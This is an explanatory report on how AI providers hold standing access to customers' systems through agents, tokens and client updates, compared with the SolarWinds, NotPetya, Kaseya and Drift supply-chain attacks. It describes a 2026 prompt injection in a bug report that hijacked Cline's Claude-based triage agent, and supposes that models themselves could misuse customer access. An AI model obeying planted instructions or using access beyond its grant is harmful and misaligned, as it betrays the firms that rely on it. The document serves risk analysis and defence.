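# AI providers' standing access to other companies' systems

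## How AI providers come to hold access to other firms' systems

AI providers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train leading AI models and sell their use. At first, customers mostly bought written answers to questions, and employees decided what to do with them. Many firms now run agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them read files, run commands and change data. An agent needs access to the systems it works on, such as a firm's mailbox if it answers email or the firm's code if it repairs software. Firms usually grant standing access, meaning permission that stays in force between tasks, because an agent that somebody had to log in every morning would save little work.

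Each firm gives AI providers access to its systems for its own reasons, most of them routine, such as dealing with overdue invoices, slow code reviews or meeting notes that nobody writes up. Because many firms use the same few providers, a provider, or whoever controls it, can reach into many firms' systems at once, although nobody set out to make this possible.

*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports that users could connect 122 outside applications to OpenAI's ChatGPT in December 2025 and 888 by May 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, over 1,000 companies were each spending more than $1 million a year on Anthropic's model, Claude, in April 2026, double the number less than two months earlier. Spending is a rough measure of access, since a company can pay a great deal for a model that only sorts support tickets.

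### From request to action

Suppose an employee in accounts types: find the customers whose invoices are more than 60 days late, and email each of them a reminder. The model runs on the provider's servers and produces only text, so it cannot open the invoice database itself. A program with access to the database has to do that. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, the task then goes round a loop:

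1. The customer's program sends the employee's request to the model, with a list of the tools available and the inputs that each one takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool (search invoices) and its inputs (older than 60 days).
3. The customer's program reads the reply and runs the search, using whatever permissions the program has.
4. The program sends the results back to the provider's servers, along with the conversation so far.
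5. The model replies with another tool request, such as an email to send, or with a final answer that ends the loop.

As Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." The firm's program calls the provider and carries out the reply unless someone has written a rule or an approval step to stop it. The provider therefore never needs to open a connection into the firm, but whoever determines the replies still determines, within the program's permissions, what happens in the database. Anthropic also receives whatever the customer's tool returns, in this case a list of customers and what they owe, though not the tool's code.

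Anthropic's own servers carry out step 3 for a few tools, including web search and a sandbox for running code. The company says the vast majority of tool traffic still goes to tools that customers define and run.

Developers once had to write a separate connection by hand for each pairing of agent and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024, gave them a common format. A service runs an MCP server that lists the service's functions, and any agent that follows the standard can read the list and call them. *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025) recounts that Anthropic built MCP for the narrow purpose of letting Claude's desktop app reach local files and simple tools. Then OpenAI adopted it and Microsoft moved to build it into Windows. Proper authentication came later, and many servers were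 slow to add it. A security executive told Olvera that it becomes "a total disaster" to trace who did what in a company with 100,000 employees using AI this way.

Some of the early complaints are out of date. New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, a think-tank brief from the protocol's early period, objected that access tended to be all or nothing. OpenAI's *Authentication*, a newer guide for developers, tells services that need a login to follow MCP's authorization rules. ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex then acts on behalf of a particular user, who can consent to some permissions and refuse others. The brief's other concern, that a universal connector is convenient but concentrates control in the layer that does the connecting, has held up better.

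### Three arrangements

How much a provider can do depends on where the acting program runs and who keeps its credentials.

Many programmers use a coding agent on their own machine, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The program runs on the laptop with the employee's access rights, while the model stays on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that Claude Code sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. The provider need not hold any password to the firm's systems, because the credentials are on the laptop, but it does control the program. By default, Anthropic updates the standard installation in the background, and the new version takes effect at the next start. A firm can use a channel that runs about a week behind, restrict updates to a range of versions or block them altogether, but only if it sets up these controls itself. Most installations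 through package managers wait for a manual upgrade.

Refusing updates can also become impractical. After an attack on Axios, a developer tool, OpenAI changed the certificate it uses to sign its Mac apps. It ended support for older versions of the apps effective May 8, 2026, and warned that they might no longer work (OpenAI, *Axios developer tool compromise*).

Settings can reach a customer's machines in a similar way. Under Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, the customer's administrators write rules for what Claude Code may do, and each copy of the program fetches them from Anthropic's servers at startup and every hour. The rules can include shell commands that run automatically, though in an interactive session the employee must approve them first. A firm that doesn't want to use Anthropic's delivery channel can put the settings on its devices itself.

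With a hosted agent, the acting program also runs on the provider's machines, and the provider keeps the credentials. These are mostly tokens, which let a program act in a system without a password. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains that when a user connects a mailbox to ChatGPT, OpenAI stores a refresh token, a long-lived credential that its servers use to obtain short-lived ones. If a firm wants ChatGPT to search its whole file store, an administrator can give OpenAI a privileged credential. OpenAI then copies and indexes the approved content and refreshes the index hourly. OpenAI encrypts all these credentials and never shows them to the model, which makes it harder for an attacker to trick the model into revealing them. Customers can hold the master encryption keys themselves, but this only lets them cut off OpenAI's access to the credentials, because OpenAI's servers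 have to decrypt a token to use it.

Anthropic's version stores each user's credentials in a separate "vault," which holds up to 20. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the company renews expired tokens and inserts them when the agent connects to a service. If the customer archives a credential, Anthropic erases the secret, and running agents lose access to it without a restart.

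Hosted agents can work when no employee is present. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how the Japanese internet company Rakuten uses them to turn spreadsheets into weekly and monthly reports on a schedule. OpenAI sells a similar service. According to its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent in the chat service Slack generally uses a shared connection or one of its own, because Slack cannot pause the work while each person logs in. Actions that change data need human approval by default, but the employee who builds the agent can change that setting. Access then no longer depends on a particular employee being at work or making the request.

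The same coding agent can run on a programmer's own computer or on a machine the AI provider manages. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, when a programmer opens Claude Code in a web browser instead of on a laptop, Anthropic copies the code repository to a virtual machine it manages and deletes the copy after the session.

Some firms limit the provider's access by using its model through a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models through a service named Bedrock and runs them in accounts that the model makers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The customer's own application takes any actions, using credentials that the customer keeps. But buying through a cloud company does not always separate the customer from the provider. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the party that processes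 the data for Claude Platform on AWS, for Claude in Microsoft Foundry and for one of two offerings on Google Cloud. The cloud company processes the data for Bedrock and the other Google offering. The product names are so similar that a buyer could easily confuse them.

The terms of access can also change. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Bedrock customers could use it only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, an angry post from a security research firm, noted that AWS said the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said it would stay in the customer's AWS environment. AWS has since retreated, and its *Data retention* now states that Anthropic does not receive the content. It also states that AWS keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days and may have its own staff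 review it, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. The change matters a great deal to customers that chose Bedrock to keep their data away from Anthropic, but the two suppliers made that decision and could change the terms again.

### Six levers

A provider can have up to six ways to affect what happens at a customer: changing the model, changing the hidden instructions, updating the client program, using stored tokens, reading logs, and cutting off service. Hidden instructions are text that goes to the model before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. The table uses Bedrock as the example of a cloud company and assumes that the customer wrote the application that calls the model.

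| Lever | Coding agent on an employee's machine | Agent hosted by the provider | Model reached through Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model | Yes | Yes | Only with AWS, which runs the model |
| Change hidden instructions | Yes, where the provider writes them | Yes, where the provider writes them | No, the customer writes them |
| Update the client program | Yes by default; the customer can delay or block it | Yes, since the provider runs the program | No |
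| Use stored tokens | No, but the program can use credentials on the machine | Yes | No |
| Read logs | Yes, for as long as it keeps them | Yes | No; AWS keeps and may review some |
| Cut off service | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through its terms with AWS |

Using Bedrock limits Anthropic's access less if the firm runs Claude Code on a Bedrock model. Anthropic no longer hosts the model, but its program is still on the firm's laptops.

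Of the ways a provider can affect a customer's systems, changing the model is the hardest for the customer to monitor. The customer sees the model's name and replies but not its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If a provider put slightly different weights behind the same name, the customer could tell only from the replies.

AI providers' access to customers' data through logs has been growing. By default, Anthropic deletes what business customers send through its API, and what the model returns, within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and separate agreements, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Some customers had negotiated that it keep nothing. For its Fable and Mythos models, however, Anthropic requires 30 days' retention unless it has expressly authorized an exception or the customer qualifies for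 a program that puts the safety records in the customer's own storage. Transcripts from its hosted agents remain until the customer deletes them. Anthropic presents the 30-day rule as a way to catch new kinds of attack, which may well be right, but the rule also means that Anthropic keeps more of its customers' material when they use its strongest models.

Everything in the table comes from the companies' own documents, and the assurances differ in kind. AWS says that model makers *cannot* enter the accounts where their models run, which is a claim about how it built the system, but its statement that it does not share content with model makers describes current practice.

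### Granted, used and latent access

Access granted is what the customer's permissions allow, and access used is what the agent does during its tasks. Latent access is access that the provider does not use but could use, or be made to use, through means it already has. The example of an invented firm shows how much the three can differ. All numbers in the next three paragraphs are illustrative except Anthropic's limit on credentials and Axios' count of customers.

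A wholesaler has 1,000 employees. Its 200 programmers and analysts run a coding agent on laptops that can reach eight systems: the code repository, the build server, the cloud account and five internal databases. Another 300 office workers use a hosted agent from the same provider. Each of them connects it to five services (mail, calendar, files, chat and customer records), creating 1,500 tokens in total. An administrator adds one privileged credential that lets the agent search all 1,000 employees' files. A customer-service program calls a model through Bedrock and can reach the order database and the refund system. Together, the agents and the program can reach 15 systems. The provider holds 1,501 credentials and supplies the coding agent that runs on 200 laptops.

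On an ordinary day, 100 of the office staff use the hosted agent and each needs two services, so 200 credentials, about 13 percent, are in use. The other 1,301 are idle but still valid. The gap between the access used and the access available is wider on the laptops, where latent access can exceed what was granted. The programmers allowed the agent to edit files and run tests. But it runs under their accounts, so unless the firm has restricted it, an altered version could do anything the programmers can do, including things nobody agreed to.

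At Anthropic's limit of 20 credentials per vault, the same 300 people could register 6,000. If 1,000 firms like this one each registered about 1,500, a single provider would hold about 1.5 million credentials. Axios counted about that many firms among Anthropic's million-dollar customers. Real customers surely vary a great deal, so this total only illustrates how quickly modest grants add up.

OpenAI limits how its staff can use the credentials it holds by restricting who can reach the key store and logging their access. These measures should stop a careless employee and slow down a thief, but OpenAI runs them and could choose not to follow them. It does not control the customer's power to revoke a token or the records kept by the outside service. Misuse could still be hard to detect from those records, because OpenAI sends all app traffic through its own ranges of internet addresses. A mail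 service that receives a request from one of these addresses cannot tell from the address alone whether an OpenAI employee asked for it.

Code that a model has already written also keeps running after the firm has revoked the token, cancelled the contract, removed the program and deleted every other credential. If each of the wholesaler's 200 programmers and analysts accepts ten changes a week from the agent, the firm adds about 100,000 changes in a year of 50 working weeks. A flaw in any of them, accidental or deliberate, stays until somebody finds it.

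### How concentrated the market is

The most frequently quoted figure gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a combined 88 percent of the business market for models. It comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so gains when Anthropic looks dominant. It is hard to dispute that a few large suppliers dominate the market, but the exact percentage deserves less trust. The figure also measures sales, not the access that customers have given providers to their systems.

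For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers, collected more than 13,000 public documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026, and extracted from them a network of about 9,700 organizations. They call an organization upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its work with AI. They argue that these dependencies create power, because an upstream firm's behavior affects everyone below it. Their map is most detailed around the big model developers and leaves out private deals, as they acknowledge. It records who supplies whom, but it was not designed to count how many mailboxes or code repositories a supplier can enter, which would be a more direct measure of access.

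Most large firms seem to spread their business across several AI providers. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, reports that 81 percent of enterprises run three or more families of models, up from 68 percent. Messer is an entrepreneur who urges companies to build on dozens of specialized models and avoid depending on the big providers, and the figures, which come from his own chart, support his case. A model family is also not quite the same as a provider.

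If firms are in fact moving to several AI providers, they are better protected against losing service, but more companies could misuse access to their systems. A firm with three suppliers can carry on when one of them cuts it off or changes its model for the worse. But every hosted agent needs its own tokens. If the wholesaler's 300 office workers connected a second provider's agent to the same five services, there would be 3,000 user tokens instead of 1,500, and two outside companies could open each mailbox. MCP makes it easier to add a provider, since a service that has set up one server can admit any provider's agent through it.

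### Who might use it

A provider's leaders could order staff to use its access to customers' systems. An insider with the right permissions, such as someone who can reach the token store or sign a software update, could use it without orders. An intruder who breaks into the provider could use whatever access the compromised systems control, and could use stolen tokens just as their owner does. A government could compel or pressure the provider. Securosis raised this possibility about the Fable data on Bedrock, citing the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. The models themselves could also misuse the access, since they already write the requests that customers' programs carry out.

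## The SolarWinds compromise and other attacks through software updates

Ordinary software companies had this kind of access to their customers' systems before anyone sold AI agents, and spies and criminals had learned to exploit it. The best-documented case is SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells programs for managing computer networks. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid a backdoor (a concealed way in) in one of the company's updates. This was a supply-chain attack, in which attackers compromise one supplier to reach the many customers who trust it. About 18,000 customers downloaded the update, but the SVR broke into only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. Whatever kept it from breaking into the rest might not limit an attacker with capable AI agents.

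### An update with a genuine signature

SolarWinds' Orion software lets IT staff monitor and configure a whole network from one place, so it needs to log in to many systems. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, says administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges," which made it a valuable target. Coding agents get broad rights for much the same reason.

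Nobody has established how the attackers first got in. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, they used stolen credentials and spent at least nine months studying the company's development systems and email before they first tried anything, in October 2019, which puts their entry at about January 2019. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, dated the break-in to September 2019 in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021). GAO revised the date to January 2019 in *Cybersecurity* (2022).

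Programmers write source code, which people can read. A build system converts it into the finished program, and the company signs the result with a digital certificate so that customers' computers can check where it came from. The attackers planted a tool in SolarWinds' build system that added the backdoor during the conversion, according to *SUNSPOT*, a report by CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that investigated. They left the source code alone, so a programmer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds itself signed the infected update, so the signature was genuine.

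In October 2019, the attackers tested whether harmless code they had inserted would reach the finished product. From late March 2020, customers who installed the compromised updates got the real backdoor. At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Senator Marco Rubio said the most insidious part of the operation was that it exploited the standard security advice to install updates as they come out.

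### From 18,000 customers to about 100

The backdoor did nothing for at least two weeks after installation. It then contacted a server that the attackers controlled, and in most cases they went no further. For a few victims, they sent in a second program, which let them work inside the network by hand. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) estimates that they spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools, and started the hands-on work as early as May. In June they removed their malicious code from SolarWinds' build system. Microsoft suggests that they had enough interesting targets by then.

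The published counts differ because they measure different things. SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. The company estimated that at most 18,000 customers downloaded the infected versions. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others put it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not reach the attackers. The White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) says the SVR could spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems.

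The figure of nine agencies and about 100 companies comes from the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021). SolarWinds estimates, from a sample of internet traffic records, that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through Orion. The company had reason to prefer a low number, but its estimate is close to the White House's. The two may cover different victims, since CISA found that the attackers had entered some organizations by other routes, such as guessing passwords. By the White House's count, the attackers exploited about 0.6 percent of the customers who downloaded the update.

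Labor is part of the explanation. CRN's *Infected SolarWinds Updates Used To Compromise Multiple Organizations* quotes Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security firm FireEye, as saying that each attack required "meticulous planning and manual interaction." Microsoft found that the attackers prepared different tools for every machine they entered, with different file names and different servers to report to, so that a victim who found one copy could not use it to find the others. It called this "an incredible effort normally not seen with other adversaries." The tools also arrived between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. UTC, which resembles office hours. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in CBS News' *How Russian spies hacked the Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce Departments* that more than 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the attacks. That was a guess, and Microsoft had a reason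 to overstate the number because the attackers had breached it too.

The attackers were also afraid of being found, since every additional break-in put the whole operation at risk. They separated the second program from the backdoor, apparently so that a victim who discovered the program would not trace it back to Orion.

The SVR may also have pursued only about 100 of the 18,000 organizations because it had no use for most of the others. The victims it chose included agencies of obvious interest to a foreign government and many technology companies, some of whose products could have enabled further intrusions. If the SVR already had what it wanted by June, the gap between 18,000 and 100 is weaker evidence of what it was able to do.

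### How FireEye found it

FireEye, which investigates break-ins, was one of the customers the SVR chose to exploit. In November 2020 its security staff noticed that an employee had two phones registered for login codes. They called the employee, who had registered only one. FireEye assigned almost 100 people to the investigation. After they had run out of other leads, the earliest trace of the intruders was on a server running Orion. They analyzed Orion's code and found the backdoor. According to CBS News, the attackers had rewritten 4,032 of the product's millions of lines of code.

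FireEye disclosed the compromise on December 13, 2020, in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. The same day, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion systems. By then, the first infected updates had been circulating for more than eight months.

No government system had detected the compromise. The attackers worked from servers inside the United States, where the National Security Agency may not monitor private networks. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, wondered whether the country would still not know about the compromise if FireEye had not investigated its own breach and chosen to report it, which no law required. The largest AI providers are also American companies, so the agency may not monitor most of what passes between them and their American customers.

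### Would capable agents remove the limit?

Agents would remove much of the labor limit on such attacks. Once inside a network, the SVR's people spent their time mapping systems, reading email, deciding which accounts mattered and writing slightly different versions of the same tools. Most of this is reading and software work, which firms now buy agents to do. An attacker who can run thousands of agents at once does not need thousands of engineers. Microsoft was impressed by the effort that went into varying the tools for each machine, but agents would make this one of the easiest parts of the job.

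The risk of exposure is harder to remove. One discovery is enough to end the operation, because FireEye or a similar organization will warn everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that each organization the attackers enter has a 1 in 1,000 chance, *p*, of noticing the intrusion and tracing it to the update, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* organizations does so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 109 victims, the attackers stay hidden about 90 percent of the time. With 18,000, their chance of staying hidden is about 1 in 66 million. Even if careful agents cut the chance of detection at each victim tenfold, an attacker who enters all 18,000 stays hidden only about 17 percent of the time.

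The real odds are unknown, and they also depend on how defenders use their own agents. FireEye needed almost 100 investigators, and Microsoft assigned 500 engineers to study the attack, so agents could save defenders labor too. But an organization has to suspect something before it can send agents to investigate, and FireEye first became suspicious because of a single phone.

Recent cases still look much like SolarWinds. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), a July report from Google's security researchers, found that tampering with a company's own code or updates "remains rare" and that most of the cases it identified in 2025 and early 2026 were espionage against deliberately few targets. In early 2026, for example, attackers compromised the installers of DAEMON Tools, a Windows program, and used them to survey a broad set of victims in Russia, Brazil and Turkey. They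 then sent their advanced tools only to selected victims, including government and scientific bodies in Belarus and Thailand. Attackers by then had far better AI than the SVR had in 2020, yet they were still choosing a few targets by hand. This suggests that they held back because they wanted to avoid exposure and had little interest in the other victims, not only because they were short of staff.

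Attacks on free, publicly shared code are easier to carry out, and the number of malicious packages that researchers identified rose by 1,444 percent from 2024 to 2025. Vanderlee and Carrera expect AI to speed up the growth. But defenders usually discover these attacks much faster. In the March 2026 attack on the developer tool Axios, which led OpenAI to replace its signing certificate, the malicious versions stayed up for less than three hours. Developers download the tool more than 100 million times a week, or about 1.8 million times every three hours on average, though many of those downloads would have been of older versions.

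Google's researchers advise firms to wait at least a day before installing a new package, so that others have time to find any problems. This works against attacks that are discovered quickly, but it would not have stopped the SolarWinds backdoor, which stayed dormant for two weeks and undiscovered for months. Claude Code's delayed update channel has the same weakness.

### Attackers who did not need to hide

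The SVR's need for secrecy protected most SolarWinds customers, because the agency could not enter all of their systems without being caught. An attacker who wanted to cause damage would not have to limit its targets this way. Warner warned that the intrusion could have been "exponentially worse." Jon Miller, who builds cyber weapons for US intelligence agencies, told CBS News that adding the ability to destroy every computer on a network would have taken a couple of dozen lines of code. Rubio agreed that a disruptive operation on this scale could have caused mass chaos, but noted that the evidence showed only espionage.

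Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, had already carried out a destructive attack. In 2017 it broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a tax program that a large share of Ukrainian businesses used, and tampered with its updates. On June 27 it used them to release NotPetya, which spread using stolen passwords and a leaked American hacking tool. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand but had no working way to restore the data if victims paid. According to Smith, it damaged more than 10 percent of Ukraine's computers in a single day. Cash machines stopped working and shops could not take cards.

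NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine, and Microsoft counted infections in 65 countries on the first day. The Danish shipping company Maersk used M.E.Doc at its office in Odesa, and NotPetya spread from there through the company's worldwide network. Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and put its losses at up to $300 million. The drugmaker Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. US officials estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. There is no reliable count of the firms affected, partly because many had never bought M.E.Doc and were infected through a subsidiary or a partner.

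On July 2, 2021, REvil, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, attacked businesses through a tool that Kaseya sells to IT contractors. The contractors use it to manage the computers of many small firms at once, with the right to install software on all of them. REvil exploited a flaw in the servers that the contractors ran and used those servers to send the contractors' clients a fake update, which encrypted the clients' files. It did not tamper with Kaseya's own updates. Kaseya said the gang had directly compromised fewer than 60 of its customers, but through them it reached between 800 and 1,500 other businesses. One victim was a supplier to the Swedish grocery chain Coop, which had to close most of its 800 stores because the tills stopped working.

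REvil demanded $70 million for a key that would unlock all the victims' files. Kaseya obtained a key about three weeks later and said it had not paid. The $70 million was a ransom demand, though it is sometimes quoted as the damage. The losses were spread over hundreds of small firms, and there is no official total to compare with the one for NotPetya.

| | SolarWinds, 2020 | NotPetya, 2017 | Kaseya, 2021 |
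|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Russia's SVR | Russia's GRU | The REvil gang |
| Route | Tampered build of Orion | Tampered updates to a tax program | Flaw in IT contractors' servers |
| Reach | Up to 18,000 customers | Computers in 65 countries | Fewer than 60 contractors and up to 1,500 of their clients |
| What followed | Break-ins by hand at about 109 organizations | Automatic destruction | Automatic encryption |
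| Losses | Stolen email and files; no official total | About $10 billion | $70 million demanded; no official total |
| Discovery after the attackers began to act | Months | Hours | Hours |

Skilled people had to prepare the two automatic attacks, but almost nobody had to work on any particular victim. The attacks were also crude. NotPetya could wipe a shipping company's computers, but it could not read the company's contracts or reroute its containers. Until recently, an attacker who wanted to do something more sophisticated had to limit it to a few victims. Capable agents could let an attacker do sophisticated things to many victims at once, for as long as the attacker can avoid being stopped.

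### What changed afterwards

The United States formally blamed the SVR in April 2021, expelled ten Russian diplomats and sanctioned six Russian technology companies that supported the country's intelligence services. Russia denied involvement. Each of the nine agencies had to bring in independent reviewers to confirm that the intruders were gone, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021). GAO later found that agencies had been slow to share information and that some had kept too few records for investigators to work with. Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, gave no figure when asked for the cost to the government.

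In May 2021 President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that covered how the government buys software. Under it, the White House budget office told agencies in 2022 to have their software suppliers sign statements that they followed secure development practices, including protecting their build systems. The suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, and a company that did not know it had intruders could have signed in good faith. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for.

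The same order created a board to investigate major incidents, similar to the one for plane crashes. Warner had suggested such a board at the hearing. The order required the board to start with SolarWinds, but the board instead examined a flaw in widely used free software and never published a review of SolarWinds. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about the company's security. The law firm Alston & Bird describes it as the SEC's first formal action against a chief information security officer. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024, and the two sides announced a settlement the next year. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped what was left with prejudice,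 so it cannot bring the same claims again. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an abrupt end. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the decision was a matter of discretion and does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. No court decided whether the company had misled anyone, so an AI provider that overstated its own security would learn little from the outcome.

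The most concrete change was at SolarWinds itself, which now builds its software in three separate environments with separate logins and compares the results. To go unnoticed, an intruder would have to tamper with all three in the same way. AI providers could do this for the programs they install on customers' machines. Doing the same for their models would be much harder, because training a model is very expensive and two training runs do not produce identical weights. A provider can check that the weights it is running are the ones it tested, but this does not show whether somebody interfered with the training.

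### Where the comparison with AI providers fails

SolarWinds' managers did not know about the backdoor, and the attackers had to spend months learning how the company worked without alerting its staff. The case is therefore a good guide to what an intruder could do after breaking into an AI provider, and a fair guide to what a dishonest employee could do. It is a poor guide to what the provider's own leaders, or a government with their cooperation, could do, because they would not have to break in and could order changes to the product openly or under some pretext.

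An AI provider that attacked its customers would also have more to lose than the SVR did. The SVR hid behind SolarWinds' name, and the United States responded with sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. An attack by a provider would be traceable to the provider itself, which could lose its whole business once customers found out. It would need any engineers who understood what they were doing to keep quiet. These risks should deter a company that wants to keep selling software, but they are less of a deterrent if its leaders expect to gain so much that they no longer need customers.

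The backdoor in Orion gave the attackers access, but they still had to decide which files to read and which accounts to take over. An AI agent makes such choices as part of the product, so whoever controls it would not need to secretly install a second program. An attack would also be harder to tell apart from the agent's ordinary behavior. Network management software has no good reason to start contacting unfamiliar servers, but an agent that opens 40 documents and writes to a database may just be doing what someone asked.

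FireEye solved the case because it had a copy of Orion on its own server and could take the program apart line by line. A customer of a hosted agent has no such copy. Even if investigators had the model's weights, they would find billions of numbers rather than readable code like the 4,032 lines in the SolarWinds attack. The provider could also change one customer's model for an afternoon and then change it back. Investigators would then have to rely on records of what the agent did, many of which the provider keeps.

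## Stolen tokens and hijacked AI tools, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 thieves took data from companies around the world using tokens they had stolen, which the companies had given to the supplier of an AI chat product. They did this without delivering any code to the companies, unlike the SolarWinds attackers, who first had to get a malicious program onto their victims' servers.

The product was Drift, a chatbot that answers visitors on corporate websites. It belonged to Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Many firms use Salesforce, an online service, to store records of their customers, sales and support requests. Drift's customers could connect it to their Salesforce accounts, and a token kept each connection open.

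### The Drift breach

Salesloft later confirmed that intruders were in its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. The intruders used the tokens to read customers' Salesforce accounts from August 8 until at least August 18. Google's threat researchers, who track the group as UNC6395, told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The White House's figure of about 100 companies for SolarWinds is a stricter count because it covers only actual break-ins.

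CyberInsider reports that the thieves exported records of users, accounts, sales prospects and support cases. They then searched the records for passwords and for keys to other services, including AWS and the data storage company Snowflake. Support cases sometimes contain passwords because customers paste them into requests for help. According to McDermott Will & Schulte, some affected companies believe the thieves also wanted contact details and support information for later attacks.

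On August 20 Salesloft announced that it had detected a "security issue" in Drift that day. Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) dates Salesloft's confirmation to August 19. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, points out that Salesloft gave no sign that anyone had already stolen them. Google published its warning about the thefts on August 26.

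The breach turned out to extend beyond Salesforce. On August 9, the thieves had also read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email connection, according to the security firm Wiz. Google canceled those tokens and switched off the connection. Salesforce and Salesloft canceled theirs and removed Drift from Salesforce's app store. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that by the end of the month Google was telling customers to treat the tokens for all of Drift's connections as compromised.

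Canceling the tokens stopped the thieves from using them again, but they still had the data they had taken. Each customer had to work out which passwords and keys were in the stolen records and replace them before somebody tried to use them.

### Why valid tokens were enough

Google said the thefts did not involve any flaw in Salesforce's platform. Salesforce's servers received valid tokens and returned the records those tokens gave access to. A program with a token bypasses the login page, so it doesn't need a password or a code from a phone. The Drift thieves therefore had no reason to register a phone for login codes, the step that exposed the SolarWinds intruders at FireEye.

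The Drift thieves took refresh tokens, the long-lived credentials that hosted AI agents also rely on. OpenAI stores this type when a user connects a mailbox to ChatGPT. Anyone who got a usable copy of an AI provider's token store would therefore have the same kind of access as the Drift thieves, without needing to alter the model or wait for anyone to install an update. At the invented wholesaler described earlier, the thief would have 1,501 credentials, one of which opens all 1,000 employees' files.

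Salesforce accounts are also set up much alike across companies, so a query that worked on one customer's records probably worked on many others with few changes. This may help explain how the Drift thieves got through so many accounts in about ten days. The SVR, by contrast, had to learn the layout of each network it entered. Office agents mostly connect to a few common mail, calendar and file services, which would be just as convenient for a thief.

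Many office agents can send email and edit files, so a thief with their tokens could do more than read data. A person usually has to approve these actions, but the approval step is part of the provider's own software. A thief who sends the token straight to the mail service bypasses it.

AI providers have some protections against this. OpenAI encrypts the tokens, so a thief who copied the database without the keys couldn't use them. Because OpenAI's app traffic comes from its own ranges of internet addresses, an outside service could also refuse OpenAI's tokens when they arrive from any other address. That would stop a thief working from a rented server, but not one already operating inside OpenAI's systems.

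Canceling every token would also be a harder decision for an AI provider's customers than it was for Drift's. Most companies can manage for a few weeks without a chatbot on their website. If all of a large AI provider's tokens stopped working at once, its hosted agents would stop at every customer, including agents that by then handled invoices and support requests. Whoever had to decide would want to be very sure of the breach first, and the thieves could keep reading data in the meantime.

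### Cline and the unclaimed packages

Two cases from 2026 involved AI tools at the customer's end, and neither required a break-in at an AI provider.

Cline is a coding assistant that programmers install on their own machines. Its developers used an automated agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort problem reports from the public. In January 2026 an attacker submitted a report containing a hidden instruction to the agent. By also exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker got unauthorized software into an official Cline update. Krebs on Security (2026), drawing on an analysis by the security firm grith.ai, reports that this put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on thousands of systems with full access to each machine. Like the SVR, the attacker used a genuine update from a trusted supplier, but this update installed an agent, which can carry out many different tasks without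 anyone writing a new program for each. grith.ai pointed out that programmers had authorized Cline to act for them, and the compromised Cline passed that authority to an agent they had never chosen.

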